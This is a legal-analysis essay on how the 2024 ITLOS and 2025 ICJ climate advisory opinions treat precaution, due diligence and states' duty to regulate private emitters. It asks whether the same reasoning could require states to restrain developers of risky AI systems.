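# Precaution in the 2024 and 2025 climate advisory opinions, and whether states must restrain developers of risky AI

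## The two courts, their opinions and the law they started from

In May 2024 and July 2025, two international courts advised on what states owe each other over climate change. Both held that a state must regulate the private companies under its jurisdiction that emit greenhouse gases. Both also drew on the precautionary approach, the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible damage. The same reasoning might require states to curb the private companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI systems before scientists have settled every question about the harm. Nobody asked either court about this, so an answer has to come from the general law that the judges applied to emissions, and most of that law is older than the two opinions.

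The International Court of Justice (ICJ), in The Hague, is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. A 2025 briefing note from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States*, describes it as the only court with both general and universal jurisdiction. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), in Hamburg, is a specialist court for one treaty, the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has 170 parties.

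ITLOS received its request first. On 12 December 2022 the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law, an intergovernmental body, asked what the parties to the convention must do to prevent marine pollution from greenhouse gas emissions and to protect the sea from the effects of climate change. *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024), a press release from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, reports that the judges answered both questions unanimously on 21 May 2024. The UN General Assembly put two wider questions to the ICJ on 29 March 2023, in a resolution that had 132 co-sponsors and passed without a vote. It asked what international law as a whole obliges states to do to protect the climate system, and what legal consequences follow for states that have caused it significant harm. The ICJ replied on 23 July 2025,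 also unanimously, in a text that the United Nations circulated as *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The judges of each court agreed on the answers but not necessarily on every reason for them. Five ITLOS judges appended declarations, and members of the ICJ appended declarations and separate opinions.

Neither opinion is binding. An ICJ judgment in a dispute between two states binds those two, but when the Court answers a question from a UN organ, the organ may choose whether to give effect to the answer, as IISD notes. Advisory opinions carry weight because the judges claim to state existing law. The ICJ insists in the United Nations text that it "states the existing law and does not legislate" (para. 48), and it confined its reply to obligations that already exist (para. 100). If it got the law right, states had those obligations before the opinion, and a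 government that rejects the opinion is disagreeing with a unanimous court about the content of law that binds it anyway. Governments are free to disagree, but later judges build on such opinions. In a binding 2010 judgment, the ICJ relied on a sentence about environmental harm from its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. In 2025 it repeatedly cited the ITLOS climate opinion when explaining what care states must take.

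The Court did not find any particular state in breach. Such a finding would require examining that state's conduct and may raise hard questions about causation and how to apportion responsibility for the harm (para. 108).

### Treaties, custom and guiding principles

A treaty binds only the states that join it, while customary international law binds states generally. Custom develops from practices that states follow because they accept them as law. The ICJ relied on states' practice and on declarations they had adopted together to find that they have a customary duty to co-operate in protecting the environment (para. 140 of the United Nations text).

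The difference matters for AI because the ITLOS opinion interprets a treaty about the sea and the climate treaties deal with emissions, so neither can be extended to companies that train language models. If states already have a general duty to restrain such companies, it most likely comes from customary international law.

Guiding principles rank below binding rules. A court uses them to interpret and apply those rules, but they create no duty by themselves. The ICJ said this most clearly about the principle that states should share the climate burden according to their past and present emissions and their means. This principle "does not establish new obligations" but bears on how to interpret treaties and determine custom (para. 151). The court also treated the precautionary approach as a guiding principle (para. 161). It did not treat "polluter pays" as one, because no climate treaty contains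 it and states have not accepted that it applies directly between them unless a treaty says so (para. 160).

Lawyers also sort obligations by what counts as a breach. Under an obligation of result, a state must deliver a specified outcome. Under an obligation of conduct, it must make the effort the law requires, and it can comply even if the harm happens. The Paris Agreement of 2015 contains both. Each party must prepare and communicate a national climate plan, and must then make its best efforts to carry it out. The duty to prevent significant harm to the environment is an obligation of conduct. The ICJ repeated from its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide that no state can be "under an obligation to succeed, whatever the circumstances" (para. 135 of the United Nations text). A state must use the means reasonably available to it, a standard of care called due diligence.

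The Court warned against assuming that obligations of conduct are more or less onerous than obligations of result (para. 175). A government can breach an obligation of conduct by failing to pass a law, or by passing one and never enforcing it, even if it has not polluted anything itself.

### The duty to prevent harm, 1941 to 2010

The duty comes from a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes drifted across the border and damaged land in the US state of Washington. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. A private company ran the smelter, so the rule already covered private activity that a state permits.

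In 1949 the ICJ decided Corfu Channel, a case about naval mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships. The court held that a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory in ways that infringe other states' rights. Nothing in that rule is specific to the environment, so it is open to argument whether the duty covers other kinds of harm.

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court recognised that every state has a general duty to ensure that activities under its jurisdiction and control respect the environment in other states and in areas that no state controls. Including those areas extended the duty beyond relations between neighbouring states. In 2025 the Court relied on this wording against participants who wanted to limit the duty to direct cross-border harm (United Nations text, paras. 133–134).

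In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina sued Uruguay over two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river the two countries share. The International Court of Justice (2010) called prevention a customary rule that requires a state to "use all the means at its disposal" to keep activities on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing significant damage to another state's environment (para. 101), and it has repeated that wording since. The court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations to co-operate while the companies developed their plans, but not its substantive obligations to protect the environment (International Court of Justice, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, press release, 2010).

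Over these seventy years the judges moved the duty earlier. The 1941 tribunal required proof of an injury. In 2010 the Court held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment where a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, and that the state must ensure the assessment is done before the project starts (paras. 204–205).

### Prevention, precaution and Principle 15

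Prevention requires a state to act on a risk when the harm and its rough likelihood are known. The ICJ measures such a risk by the probability or foreseeability of the harm together with its severity, and it demands more of a state as these rise (para. 275 of the United Nations text). Precaution applies when there are signs of danger but scientists cannot yet say with confidence how probable the harm is or how it would come about.

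If a mill discharges a chemical that laboratories have shown to kill fish, the case for state action rests on prevention. It shifts to precaution if the chemical is new and the only evidence of risk is a handful of odd results from one laboratory. The line between the two is not sharp, since prevention also concerns risk and a state can owe it before any harm has occurred (para. 274). Some risks are presumably too speculative to require even precaution. Uruguay argued in Pulp Mills, as the International Court of Justice records, that a state need not assess "remote or purely speculative risks" (para. 203), and it is hard to see how any government could do so. The hard cases lie between established and speculative risks, and much of the argument about advanced AI is over where in that range its risks belong.

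The standard wording of precaution is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on environment and development in 1992. The Declaration is not a treaty. Under the principle's first sentence, states are to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities", to protect the environment. The second sentence sets out what the approach requires: where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against "environmental degradation".

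Almost every phrase in the precautionary principle limits its scope. The damage has to be serious or irreversible, and on an ordinary reading "serious" is a higher bar than the "significant" harm that triggers the duty to prevent. A government with weak evidence therefore has to consider only the graver harms, though the "or" means that irreversible damage may qualify without further argument about its scale.

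Under the uncertainty clause, a government cannot use lack of certainty as an excuse for waiting. The clause does not oblige the government to take any particular step or specify how much evidence amounts to a "threat". A government can still cite other reasons for waiting, most obviously cost, because the clause covers only cost-effective measures. A reporting requirement would meet that condition more easily than a ban on a whole line of business.

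Finally, Principle 15 concerns environmental degradation. An earlier opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), noted that the principle's first sentence refers to precaution in general terms, while the second narrows it to threats of serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation (para. 128). It added that the reference to states' capabilities allows the approach to differ from state to state (para. 129). Anyone who wants to invoke Principle 15 against an AI system that could help to mount a cyberattack has to explain how a principle about environmental degradation applies.

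### Precaution in the courts before 2024

In Pulp Mills, Argentina argued that its treaty with Uruguay, the 1975 Statute of the River Uruguay, takes a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove that the Orion mill would do no significant damage. It also argued that the treaty places an equal burden of proof on both sides. Uruguay replied that only an explicit treaty provision could reverse the burden. The International Court of Justice started from the old rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it (para. 162), and added that the respondent should still co-operate by providing evidence in its possession (para. 163). On precaution, it said only that a precautionary approach "may be relevant in the interpretation and application" of the treaty, but that this does not reverse the burden of proof (para. 164).

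Argentina lost two claims in the same judgment because of the ordinary burden of proof. The Court rejected its complaint about Uruguay's eucalyptus plantations because Argentina had provided no evidence for it (para. 180), and rejected another because Argentina had "not convincingly demonstrated" that Uruguay refused to co-ordinate measures for the river's ecological balance (para. 189). A state that complained about AI developers in another country would find the same burden harder to meet. Anyone can take samples from a river, but the developer of an unreleased AI system holds much of the evidence about it, and the respondent government may not have that evidence either.

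Judge Cançado Trindade thought his colleagues had wasted an opportunity. He wrote in *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* that both parties had invoked the principles of environmental law, including prevention and precaution, but that the Court, for reasons he could not understand, "preferred not to dwell upon them". His criticism was fair, because a government cannot tell from "may be relevant" when precaution is relevant or what difference it makes.

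ITLOS went further the next year, in a case that looks more like the AI question than Pulp Mills does. Nauru and Tonga were each sponsoring a commercial company that sought minerals on the deep seabed, beyond the jurisdiction of any state. Nauru had assumed it could limit its own liability and wanted to know whether it could, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The Council of the International Seabed Authority, which administers such mining, put the question of state liability to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS (Anton, Makgill and Payne, *Seabed Mining*). The chamber replied on 1 February 2011 in its first decision, which was unanimous (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17*, 2011).

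The chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea first considered the position of a state whose companies do the risky work. It said it would be unreasonable to make the state liable for every violation by persons under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to say only that private conduct is not the state's own (para. 112). Due diligence is a middle course between these positions. What it requires can change, since measures that were once diligent enough may no longer be enough given new scientific or technological knowledge, and the standard has to be "more severe for the riskier activities" (para. 117).

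The Authority's mining regulations already required sponsoring states to apply Principle 15, which turned a non-binding statement into a binding obligation (para. 127). The chamber also held that precaution is "an integral part of the general obligation of due diligence" of sponsoring states, even outside those regulations (para. 131). The obligation applies where the scientific evidence about an activity's scope and possible harm is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and a state that disregards such risks has not been diligent. The chamber cited as precedent a 1999 ITLOS order on southern bluefin tuna, in which the tribunal could not conclusively assess the parties' scientific evidence but still found that measures were urgent (para. 132). A sponsoring state must also use its legal system to oblige the companies it sponsors to take a precautionary approach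 (para. 134).

Paragraph 131 is about sponsoring states, so its low threshold of "plausible indications" does not automatically extend to other hazardous industries. A state that sponsors a contractor formally takes responsibility for it under the law of the sea convention, and a government does nothing comparable when it lets an AI company set up on its territory.

The chamber's wider claim, in paragraph 135, is more guarded. A growing number of treaties and other instruments contain the precautionary approach, many of them in the language of Principle 15, and in the chamber's view this "has initiated a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law". The chamber did not say that the approach was already custom. It counted the Pulp Mills sentence among the things that strengthen the trend, reading it alongside the rule that treaty interpreters should take account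 of other law in force between the parties. That is a generous use of a remark the ICJ made while rejecting Argentina's argument. Neither passage settles whether a state that sponsors nobody must act on plausible indications alone.

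## How the two opinions treated scientific consensus and uncertainty

In 2011, the seabed chamber held that a state sponsoring a mining company may not disregard "plausible indications" of risk. The two climate opinions applied that low threshold more widely, though not on the same legal basis. Nearly every participating government accepted the science before the judges, so they could lay down rules about uncertainty without deciding any question that depended on uncertain science. Those rules should therefore be read with some care.

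### Necessary measures and the place of science

Article 194 of the 1982 law of the sea convention requires its parties to take all measures necessary to prevent, reduce and control pollution of the marine environment, but gives no criteria for what is necessary. In its 2024 opinion, ITLOS said that each state decides on its measures but should determine them objectively, so they are not simply "whatever measures States deem necessary" (para. 206). This means considering the science, international rules and standards on climate change, and what the state has the means to do (para. 207).

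The tribunal turned for its science to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988 to assess climate research for governments. In the tribunal's view, the best available science is in the IPCC's works, "which reflect the scientific consensus" (para. 208). The tribunal cited the IPCC's 2018 conclusion that the risk of a much worse outcome is high if warming exceeds 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The IPCC also had high confidence that limiting warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C would reduce ocean warming, acidification and oxygen loss (para. 209). Keeping to the 1.5°C limit implies net zero carbon dioxide emissions worldwide around 2050 (para. 210).

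The participants disagreed about the legal consequences of findings like these. Some argued that a state must at a minimum take every measure objectively necessary to hold warming to 1.5°C without overshoot. Others replied that this would turn scientific information into a legal obligation and disregard everything else a state has to weigh (para. 211). ITLOS was closer to the second group. It said that science plays a "crucial role" but should not by itself determine the content of the measures (para. 212).

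Climate scientists can work out how fast global emissions have to fall to keep warming under a given figure, but they can't use their models to work out how much of that cut each country owes, because that depends on wealth, past emissions and what governments have promised each other.

The 1.5°C figure gained legal weight because governments had written it into the Paris Agreement. The tribunal treated the agreement's temperature goal and timeline as "particularly relevant", partly because they rest on the best available science (para. 215), and held that they inform the measures a state must take (para. 222). A state does not fulfil its duty under article 194 simply by complying with the Paris Agreement (para. 223), but the judges could compare a government's efforts with an agreed target. If states had agreed no target for a hazard, a court would have only the scientific evidence and its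 own sense of what is reasonable.

### Precaution inside the definition of pollution

ITLOS held that states do not need scientific certainty to determine what measures are necessary, and that where certainty is lacking they "must apply the precautionary approach" when they regulate marine pollution from greenhouse gases (para. 213). It held this although the law of the sea convention, which is ten years older than the Rio Declaration, does not contain the word "precautionary".

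ITLOS found support for precaution in the convention's text, which defines pollution to include potential harmful effects as well as actual ones. A state that must prevent pollution must therefore act against harm that might never happen, so the tribunal considered precaution "implicit in the very notion of pollution of the marine environment". ITLOS applied the same definition to pollution that crosses borders. Because pollution includes damage that is likely to occur, states must stop it from spreading beyond the waters where they have sovereign rights, even if nobody can yet point to any damage there (para. 248).

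This argument is weaker than it looks, because a definition that includes likely damage does not obviously cover damage of unknown likelihood, which is where precaution begins. A duty to deal with a tanker that has a cracked hull, for example, is ordinary prevention, because the damage crude oil does to a coastline is well known.

Rather than analyse the text further to fill this gap, the tribunal recalled the 2011 chamber's remark about a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. It also relied on what scientists already know, adding that precaution is "all the more necessary" for greenhouse gases because the best available science shows that they may do serious and irreversible damage to the sea.

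Later in the opinion, ITLOS made a second argument that does not depend on the definition of pollution. It repeated the chamber's statement that precaution is an integral part of due diligence. From this it concluded that a state breaches article 194 if it disregards the risks of activities under its jurisdiction or control, or does "not adequately account for" them, even where there is insufficient evidence of how probable or severe those risks are (para. 242).

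The tribunal made the 2011 rule broader and stricter. It now covers every party to the convention for marine pollution from greenhouse gases, whether or not the party sponsors anyone. The chamber had required only that a state not disregard the risk, so a government that commissioned a study and then shelved it could say that it had paid attention. Under the 2024 wording, that government would also have to show that its response was adequate. The tribunal did not repeat the phrase "plausible indications" in this paragraph, so readers must consult the 2011 opinion to learn how little evidence is enough.

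### What "stringent" adds

The tribunal described due diligence as a "variable concept" whose level depends on scientific and technological information, international rules and standards, the risk of harm and the urgency involved. It took from the seabed chamber the rule that riskier activities call for more severe standards, and it defined risk by both how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it is (para. 239).

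ITLOS then applied the rule to climate science and found that emissions pose a high risk to the sea in both respects. The IPCC had "very high confidence" that losses and damage escalate with every increment of warming, and scientists broadly agreed that warming beyond 1.5°C would have severe consequences for the marine environment. The tribunal therefore concluded that the standard of due diligence "needs to be stringent" (para. 241). It based this standard on good evidence of danger and did not rely on precaution at any step.

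Participants in the proceedings disagreed about how much the word adds. Some wanted a standard substantially above best efforts, or the most severe one available (para. 240). Others went further and argued that states must achieve a result, at least for the government's own activities (para. 237). Several argued instead that the convention requires nothing beyond what states have already accepted in the climate treaties (para. 220).

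None of them got everything they asked for. The tribunal held that article 194 imposes an obligation of conduct: a state must make its best possible efforts and "do the utmost" (para. 233). But it also warned that due diligence is not left largely to a state's discretion and is not necessarily a lighter burden, since it can be "highly demanding" (para. 257). Christina Voigt's chapter on due diligence in *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025), a collection by Tigre, Bönnemann and De Spiegeleir, uses a version of "do the utmost" as its title.

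One can fairly ask what a stringent standard requires of a state that an ordinary one does not. The tribunal did not quantify the reductions it expected. It held that implementation varies with each state's capabilities and resources, and that even a poor state must do "whatever it can" (para. 241). It is not obvious how any state could do more than that, and a government that has done little can always say it had few resources.

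Two points in the text answer the sceptic. First, ITLOS held that a state may not use its limited means as an excuse to postpone action unduly or to escape the obligation (para. 226). Second, a court would judge the measures objectively, so a government whose efforts fell well short of the agreed temperature goal would presumably have to explain the shortfall. On this reading, "stringent" means that a judge should examine the explanation closely and defer little to the government. I would not claim more than that until a court has applied the standard to a particular state in a dispute.

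The standard "can be even more stringent" where pollution crosses a border (para. 256). Greenhouse gases emitted anywhere mix into an atmosphere that every country shares, so it is hard to see when the lower standard would apply to them. The tribunal saw no convincing reason to exclude these gases from the rule on pollution spreading abroad, despite an argument that the rule could not sensibly apply to gases that build up in the air over decades (para. 251). It accepted that tracing one country's emissions to another country's damage would be difficult, but regarded this as a problem of proving causation, which does not affect whether the duty applies (para. 252). Uncertainty about who caused which damage may therefore defeat a claim for compensation, but it does not remove the duty to take care.

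### How the ICJ used the IPCC's reports

The ICJ devoted a part of its opinion to climate science. It relied primarily on the IPCC's reports, which the participants agreed were the best available science on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change (United Nations text, para. 74).

The Court also described how the IPCC works, which helps explain why there was so little to argue about. The panel has 195 member countries. Every five to seven years, its experts review thousands of scientific papers and report what researchers know. They state some findings as fact and attach a level of confidence to others. Experts and governments both review the drafts, and government representatives go through each Summary for Policymakers line by line (para. 60). A government that disputed a headline finding in The Hague would therefore have been disputing a sentence its own delegates had already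 had the chance to contest.

Some findings are stated without qualification, such as that human activities have "unequivocally" caused global warming and that surface temperature in 2011–2020 was 1.1°C above its 1850–1900 level (para. 79). For others, the IPCC gave a likelihood. It called human influence "very likely" the main driver of sea level rise since 1971, and said that this influence had "likely" increased the chance of heatwaves, droughts and tropical cyclones (para. 77). Projections vary more widely, with best estimates of warming by 2081–2100 ranging from 1.4°C to 4.4°C depending on future emissions (para. 85).

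The judges used findings graded by confidence as well as findings stated without qualification. When they concluded that the build-up of greenhouse gases "is causing significant harm" to the climate system and other parts of the environment, they counted sea level rise and extreme weather among the effects that show it (para. 278). The consensus on which the opinion rests is therefore closer to an agreed statement of what scientists know, and how firmly they know it, than to certainty on every point. That firmness differs a good deal from one finding to the next.

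The Court said that the best available science is "currently" found in the IPCC's reports (para. 278), which leaves room for other sources in the future. It treated those reports as authoritative restatements of the science as it stood when the panel published them (para. 284). Whether a particular harm to a particular state is an effect of climate change must still be decided case by case (para. 278).

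### The sliding scale

A risk of significant harm is enough to trigger the duty to prevent, whether or not some harm has already occurred (para. 274 of the United Nations text). A state must also consider the risks that current activities might pose in the long term (para. 275).

The Court adopted the ITLOS measure of risk, which combines probability with severity, and held that a state owes more care as the risk rises (para. 275).

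That rule is about the risk itself. Elsewhere the Court also tied the level of care to the strength of the evidence. It made these statements separately, but they can be arranged from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| What the state has before it | What the Court requires | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible indications of a potential risk | The state may not disregard the risk | 294 |
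| A threat of serious or irreversible damage, without full scientific certainty | It should not hold back from preventive action, and may not cite the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | 293 |
| Reliable scientific evidence of a risk of significant harm | It must take appropriate measures to prevent the harm | 293 |
| Generally recognised scientific evidence that significant harm is highly probable | A more demanding standard of due diligence, for all states | 283 |
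| A risk whose character is "indisputably established", such as climate change | A stringent standard, with heightened vigilance and prevention | 137–138 |

The Court uses weaker language when the evidence is weaker. States "are required" to act on reliable evidence, but under uncertainty they "should" not refrain from acting or delay. In the next paragraph the Court returns to firmer language, saying that a state that disregards plausible indications "would not meet its obligation of due diligence". Together, these passages require states to take a weakly supported risk seriously but leave it less clear what they must do about it. A government could read "not disregard" as a duty to investigate the risk and keep it under review. A neighbouring state would say that the government must also adopt any available cost-effective measures, and the Court's quotation of Principle 15 supports that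 reading for serious or irreversible damage.

The scale mixes the probability of harm, its gravity, and the quality of the evidence about both, which can vary independently. Engineers may know quite precisely that a dam has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given year, which gives the dam a definite place on the scale. Biologists may be unable to say whether the chance of serious harm from a newly engineered organism is one in ten or one in a million, so the organism has no definite place on it.

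So far as the Court addressed the second situation, it said that due diligence obliges a state to "actively pursue" the science it needs to judge how likely and how serious the harm is (para. 283). Without this requirement, a government could keep its obligations under the sliding scale light by declining to fund research, or by never asking a company what its own tests had shown. The requirement varies with a state's responsibilities and capabilities, and a state that cannot obtain the relevant science, or cannot properly act on it, may still be diligent even if it fails to take preventive measures. A rich country with a large research establishment could not easily use that exception.

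Like the seabed chamber, the ICJ held that the standard may rise as knowledge improves (para. 284). It also expects states to use readily available technologies that can deal with a risk, though cost may be a crucial factor in what it is reasonable to ask of them. If a technology brings risks of its own, states are expected to use it "with prudence and caution" (para. 286). Precaution can therefore count against a remedy as well as against the original hazard. For example, ITLOS noted that marine geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the ocean to counter climate change, would violate the convention if it turned one type of pollution into another (para. 231 of its opinion).

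Neither court explained how to weigh a small chance of enormous harm against a large chance of modest harm. This gap matters a great deal for advanced AI, where much of the dispute is over probability. The ICJ quoted ITLOS on assessing "the risk and level of harm combined" (para. 275), and on the natural reading an unlikely catastrophe can require as much care as a likely but minor harm. But the judges applied the formula only to climate change, where both probability and severity are high, and did not say how much weight to give each.

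### From 1979 to "indisputably established"

In 2007 the ICJ held that due diligence depends on what is reasonable in a given state's specific circumstances. In its climate opinion, the Court said that this does not exclude a general standard for all states where the overall character of the risk supports one. It found that the specific character of the climate risk is "indisputably established", that the risk is urgent, and that all states contribute to it, though very unequally, and suffer its effects (para. 137 of the United Nations text). For these reasons the standard is stringent for every state, subject to differences in responsibility and capability (paras. 137–138).

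Both opinions called the required standard of due diligence "stringent". ITLOS based this on the probability and severity of harm, while the ICJ put more weight on the universality of the risk. It is unclear whether a grave, well-documented risk created by only a handful of countries would support a similar general standard. A general standard may be unnecessary in that case, since a court could assess those countries one by one.

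The IPCC's "unequivocally" dates from 2023, and the Court's account of how climate policy developed shows that scientists were once less certain about the same risk. In 1979, experts at the First World Climate Conference said "with some confidence" that burning fossil fuels, deforestation and changes in land use had raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by about 15 per cent in a century. They were more careful about the effect, saying it "appears plausible" that more carbon dioxide can contribute to a gradual warming (para. 53). By 1985, scientists meeting at Villach in Austria thought greenhouse gases were likely to be the most important cause of climate change over the next century (para. 56). In 1988, the UN General Assembly noted emerging evidence that continued growth in greenhouse gas concentrations "could produce global warming" (para. 58).

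On the Court's scale, the 1979 statement looks very much like a plausible indication. The Court did not say so, nor did it say when the evidence became strong enough to bind states or when the standard became stringent. It acknowledged that sufficient scientific understanding of the causes of climate change bears on when obligations arose, but left the timing to cases about the responsibility of particular states (para. 97). One also cannot simply apply the 2025 scale to 1979, because no court had yet written precaution into due diligence.

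About 58 per cent of the carbon dioxide humans have emitted since industrialisation began was released before 1990, according to the IPCC figures the Court cited (para. 149 gives them for total emissions). Whether the duty already applied to those emissions could decide a large compensation claim. This is also the question that matters most to anyone worried about a newer hazard, because it concerns how early a government must act as evidence accumulates. The opinion offers a scale for this but attaches no dates to it.

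The Court said that whether a risk of significant harm exists, and how the elements of due diligence apply to it, must be determined "objectively" (para. 300). A government's own view of whether it has been diligent is therefore not decisive, even if a minister sincerely believes the danger is exaggerated.

### A mandatory approach and a guiding principle

The two opinions differ most in the status they give to precaution. In the 2024 opinion, states "must apply" it under the law of the sea convention. In the ICJ's 2025 opinion, it is only a guiding principle (para. 161 of the United Nations text), which "where applicable" guides states in determining the standard of conduct under the customary duty to prevent harm (para. 294). The ICJ similarly qualifies precaution when it describes due diligence, which includes "appropriate and, if necessary, precautionary measures" (para. 136).

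The ICJ confirmed that the climate treaties call for precautionary measures, but it did not declare precaution to be customary law. It had a good opportunity to do so in 2025, because the 2011 chamber had already seen a trend in that direction and a large number of governments took part in the case, many of which addressed the point (para. 158). The Court also kept both names, "precautionary approach or principle", and so avoided the old argument over whether precaution is a flexible approach or a firmer principle.

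Yet in paragraph 294 the Court went further than its label suggests. It agreed with the sentence about plausible indications and held that precaution is in that sense an integral part of due diligence, adding its own words "under the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment".

A commentary on the Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, calls this agreement significant but wrongly credits the quoted sentence to the 2024 ITLOS climate opinion. The ICJ cited the 2011 seabed opinion, which applied the rule to states that sponsor mining companies. The error obscures the fact that the Court extended the rule to every state.

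The same commentary interprets the low threshold as applying to threats of serious or irreversible harm, which fits the quotation from Principle 15 in the preceding paragraph. But the sentence on plausible indications refers only to "potential risks", and the paragraph ends with "significant harm", which is a lower bar. A state facing weak evidence of significant but reversible harm could therefore argue either that the low threshold applies or that it doesn't.

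Governments that want to limit the holding will cite the words "where applicable" to argue that precaution applies only where a treaty has adopted it, as the climate treaties have. I think the better reading is that precaution applies wherever its own conditions hold, meaning that the threat is sufficiently serious and the science is uncertain. The Court had already declared the principle applicable to the most directly relevant rules, which include the duty to prevent harm. It would have been odd to call precaution an integral part of that duty and mean only that some treaties contain it.

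The lack of a declaration that precaution is customary law probably makes little practical difference for environmental harm. A state that ignores plausible indications of risk fails to exercise due diligence and so breaches the customary duty to prevent significant harm. For harm outside the scope of that duty, the lack of a declaration could be decisive. The ICJ described precaution as a guiding principle, which can inform how an existing duty applies but cannot create one if no customary duty covers the harm.

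### Whether precaution changed anything

Both opinions can be read as setting a stringent standard without relying on precaution. ITLOS derived its standard in paragraph 241 from what scientists had established, and turned to precaution only in the next paragraph. Its summary of the obligation in paragraph 243 lists the best available science, the temperature goal, the states' capabilities and the high risk of irreversible harm, but not precaution. The ICJ likewise settled on a stringent standard in paragraph 138, twenty paragraphs before it quoted Principle 15.

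If the two opinions never mentioned precaution, states would still owe stringent due diligence over their emissions. It is also logically odd to call a risk indisputable and then invoke a rule meant for uncertain science.

The ICJ discussed precaution so briefly that at least one judge wanted more. The opinion was unanimous, but UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025* counts twelve separate opinions from judges not entirely satisfied with the text. Judge Charlesworth used paragraphs 2 to 7 of hers to emphasise and clarify the role of precaution and to relate it to environmental impact assessment, according to a University of Auckland commentary.

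Connecting precaution to assessments is useful because a state ordinarily uses an assessment to find out whether a plausible indication points to a real risk. The Court dealt with assessments directly after precaution (paras. 295–298) but did not say how the two relate. *Environmental Disputes*, a chapter on the Court's record in this field, makes the broader criticism that perceived judicial caution has limited the Court's ability to develop principles such as precaution with local populations in mind. That criticism applies to Pulp Mills and, to a lesser degree, to the 2025 opinion.

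Even in climate science, much remains uncertain beyond the main findings. A government may accept that the world is warming and still argue that the effect on a given fishery or stretch of coast is too unclear to justify spending money now. Under both opinions, that argument fails if the threat is serious or irreversible and a cost-effective measure is available. Precaution therefore has a practical effect, although neither court named a measure that states owe because of precaution alone.

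Precaution was a large part of the legal case for acting at all when governments wrote it into the UN climate convention in 1992, two years after the IPCC's first report and three decades before the IPCC used the word "unequivocally". The treaty became nearly universal, but its precautionary clause did not keep emissions from growing. About 42 per cent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions came between 1990 and 2019 (United Nations text, para. 80). The obligation eventually became stringent because of the scientific evidence.

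More importantly, the ICJ's low threshold for precaution does not depend on the climate consensus. The court listed precaution among the elements of due diligence in a general account of the duty to prevent environmental harm, relevant "including in the context of climate change" (para. 280). A later court might give the passage less weight because the ICJ did not need it to answer the question, and that would be normal. But a remark can gain authority through repetition. The sentence on plausible indications first appeared in an opinion about seabed mining, ITLOS built on it in 2024, and the ICJ has now applied it to a duty owed by all states.

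So the objection is right about the outcome for emissions. It does not defeat the rule, but it does affect how the opinions can be used elsewhere. The stringent standard comes from the top of the scale, where the evidence of a grave risk was very strong, and the threshold of plausible indications comes from the bottom. A lawyer who cites the low threshold to show that a state must respond to a new hazard cannot also assume that the stringent standard applies. She would have to argue that the possible harm is grave enough to require more care, even though the evidence that it will occur is weak. The Court's formula allows this argument, but neither court had to make it.

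## The duty to regulate private emitters

The duty to prevent harm binds states, but companies do most of the emitting. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025), the Cambridge climate lawyer Harro van Asselt cites a database that traces over 70 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions since the start of the Industrial Revolution to 78 companies. If a government could defend itself by saying that a company produced the emissions, the duty would cover very little of the harm. Both courts rejected that defence, but they did not make governments liable for everything companies do.

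### What a state has to put in place

In Pulp Mills, the ICJ held that due diligence means adopting appropriate rules and showing "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", which includes monitoring public and private operators. ITLOS quoted this passage in 2024 and said that a state must have legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism for the activity in question, and must be vigilant enough to make the system work (para. 235).

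The tribunal considered this obligation particularly relevant where private persons or companies carry out most of the activity, and it called greenhouse gas pollution a primary example. Like the seabed chamber in 2011, it limited the obligation, saying that a diligent state is not responsible "simply because such pollution has occurred" (para. 236). A company can therefore break a sound and well-enforced emissions law without putting its government in breach of the obligation.

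The obligation extends to all activities under a state's "jurisdiction or control". ITLOS read that phrase broadly, to include the state's territory, its continental shelf, its exclusive economic zone, and the ships and aircraft on its register (para. 247). A coastal state must therefore regulate a foreign-owned company that drills on its continental shelf.

The ICJ found the same obligation in three bodies of law. Under the Paris Agreement, each party must use its best efforts to carry out its national climate plan, including through measures on the activities of private actors (United Nations text, para. 252). The measures must be "reasonably capable" of achieving the plan's targets (para. 253). A judge can test that by asking whether the government's policies would add up to the promised cuts if everyone complied with them, which doesn't require a climate forecast.

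On customary law, the Court repeated the ITLOS list (para. 281) and applied it to emissions. The rules must aim at "deep, rapid, and sustained" reductions, bind public and private operators, and come with effective monitoring and enforcement (para. 282). The Court was less definite about human rights law, where the measures a state must take "may include" regulating private actors (para. 403).

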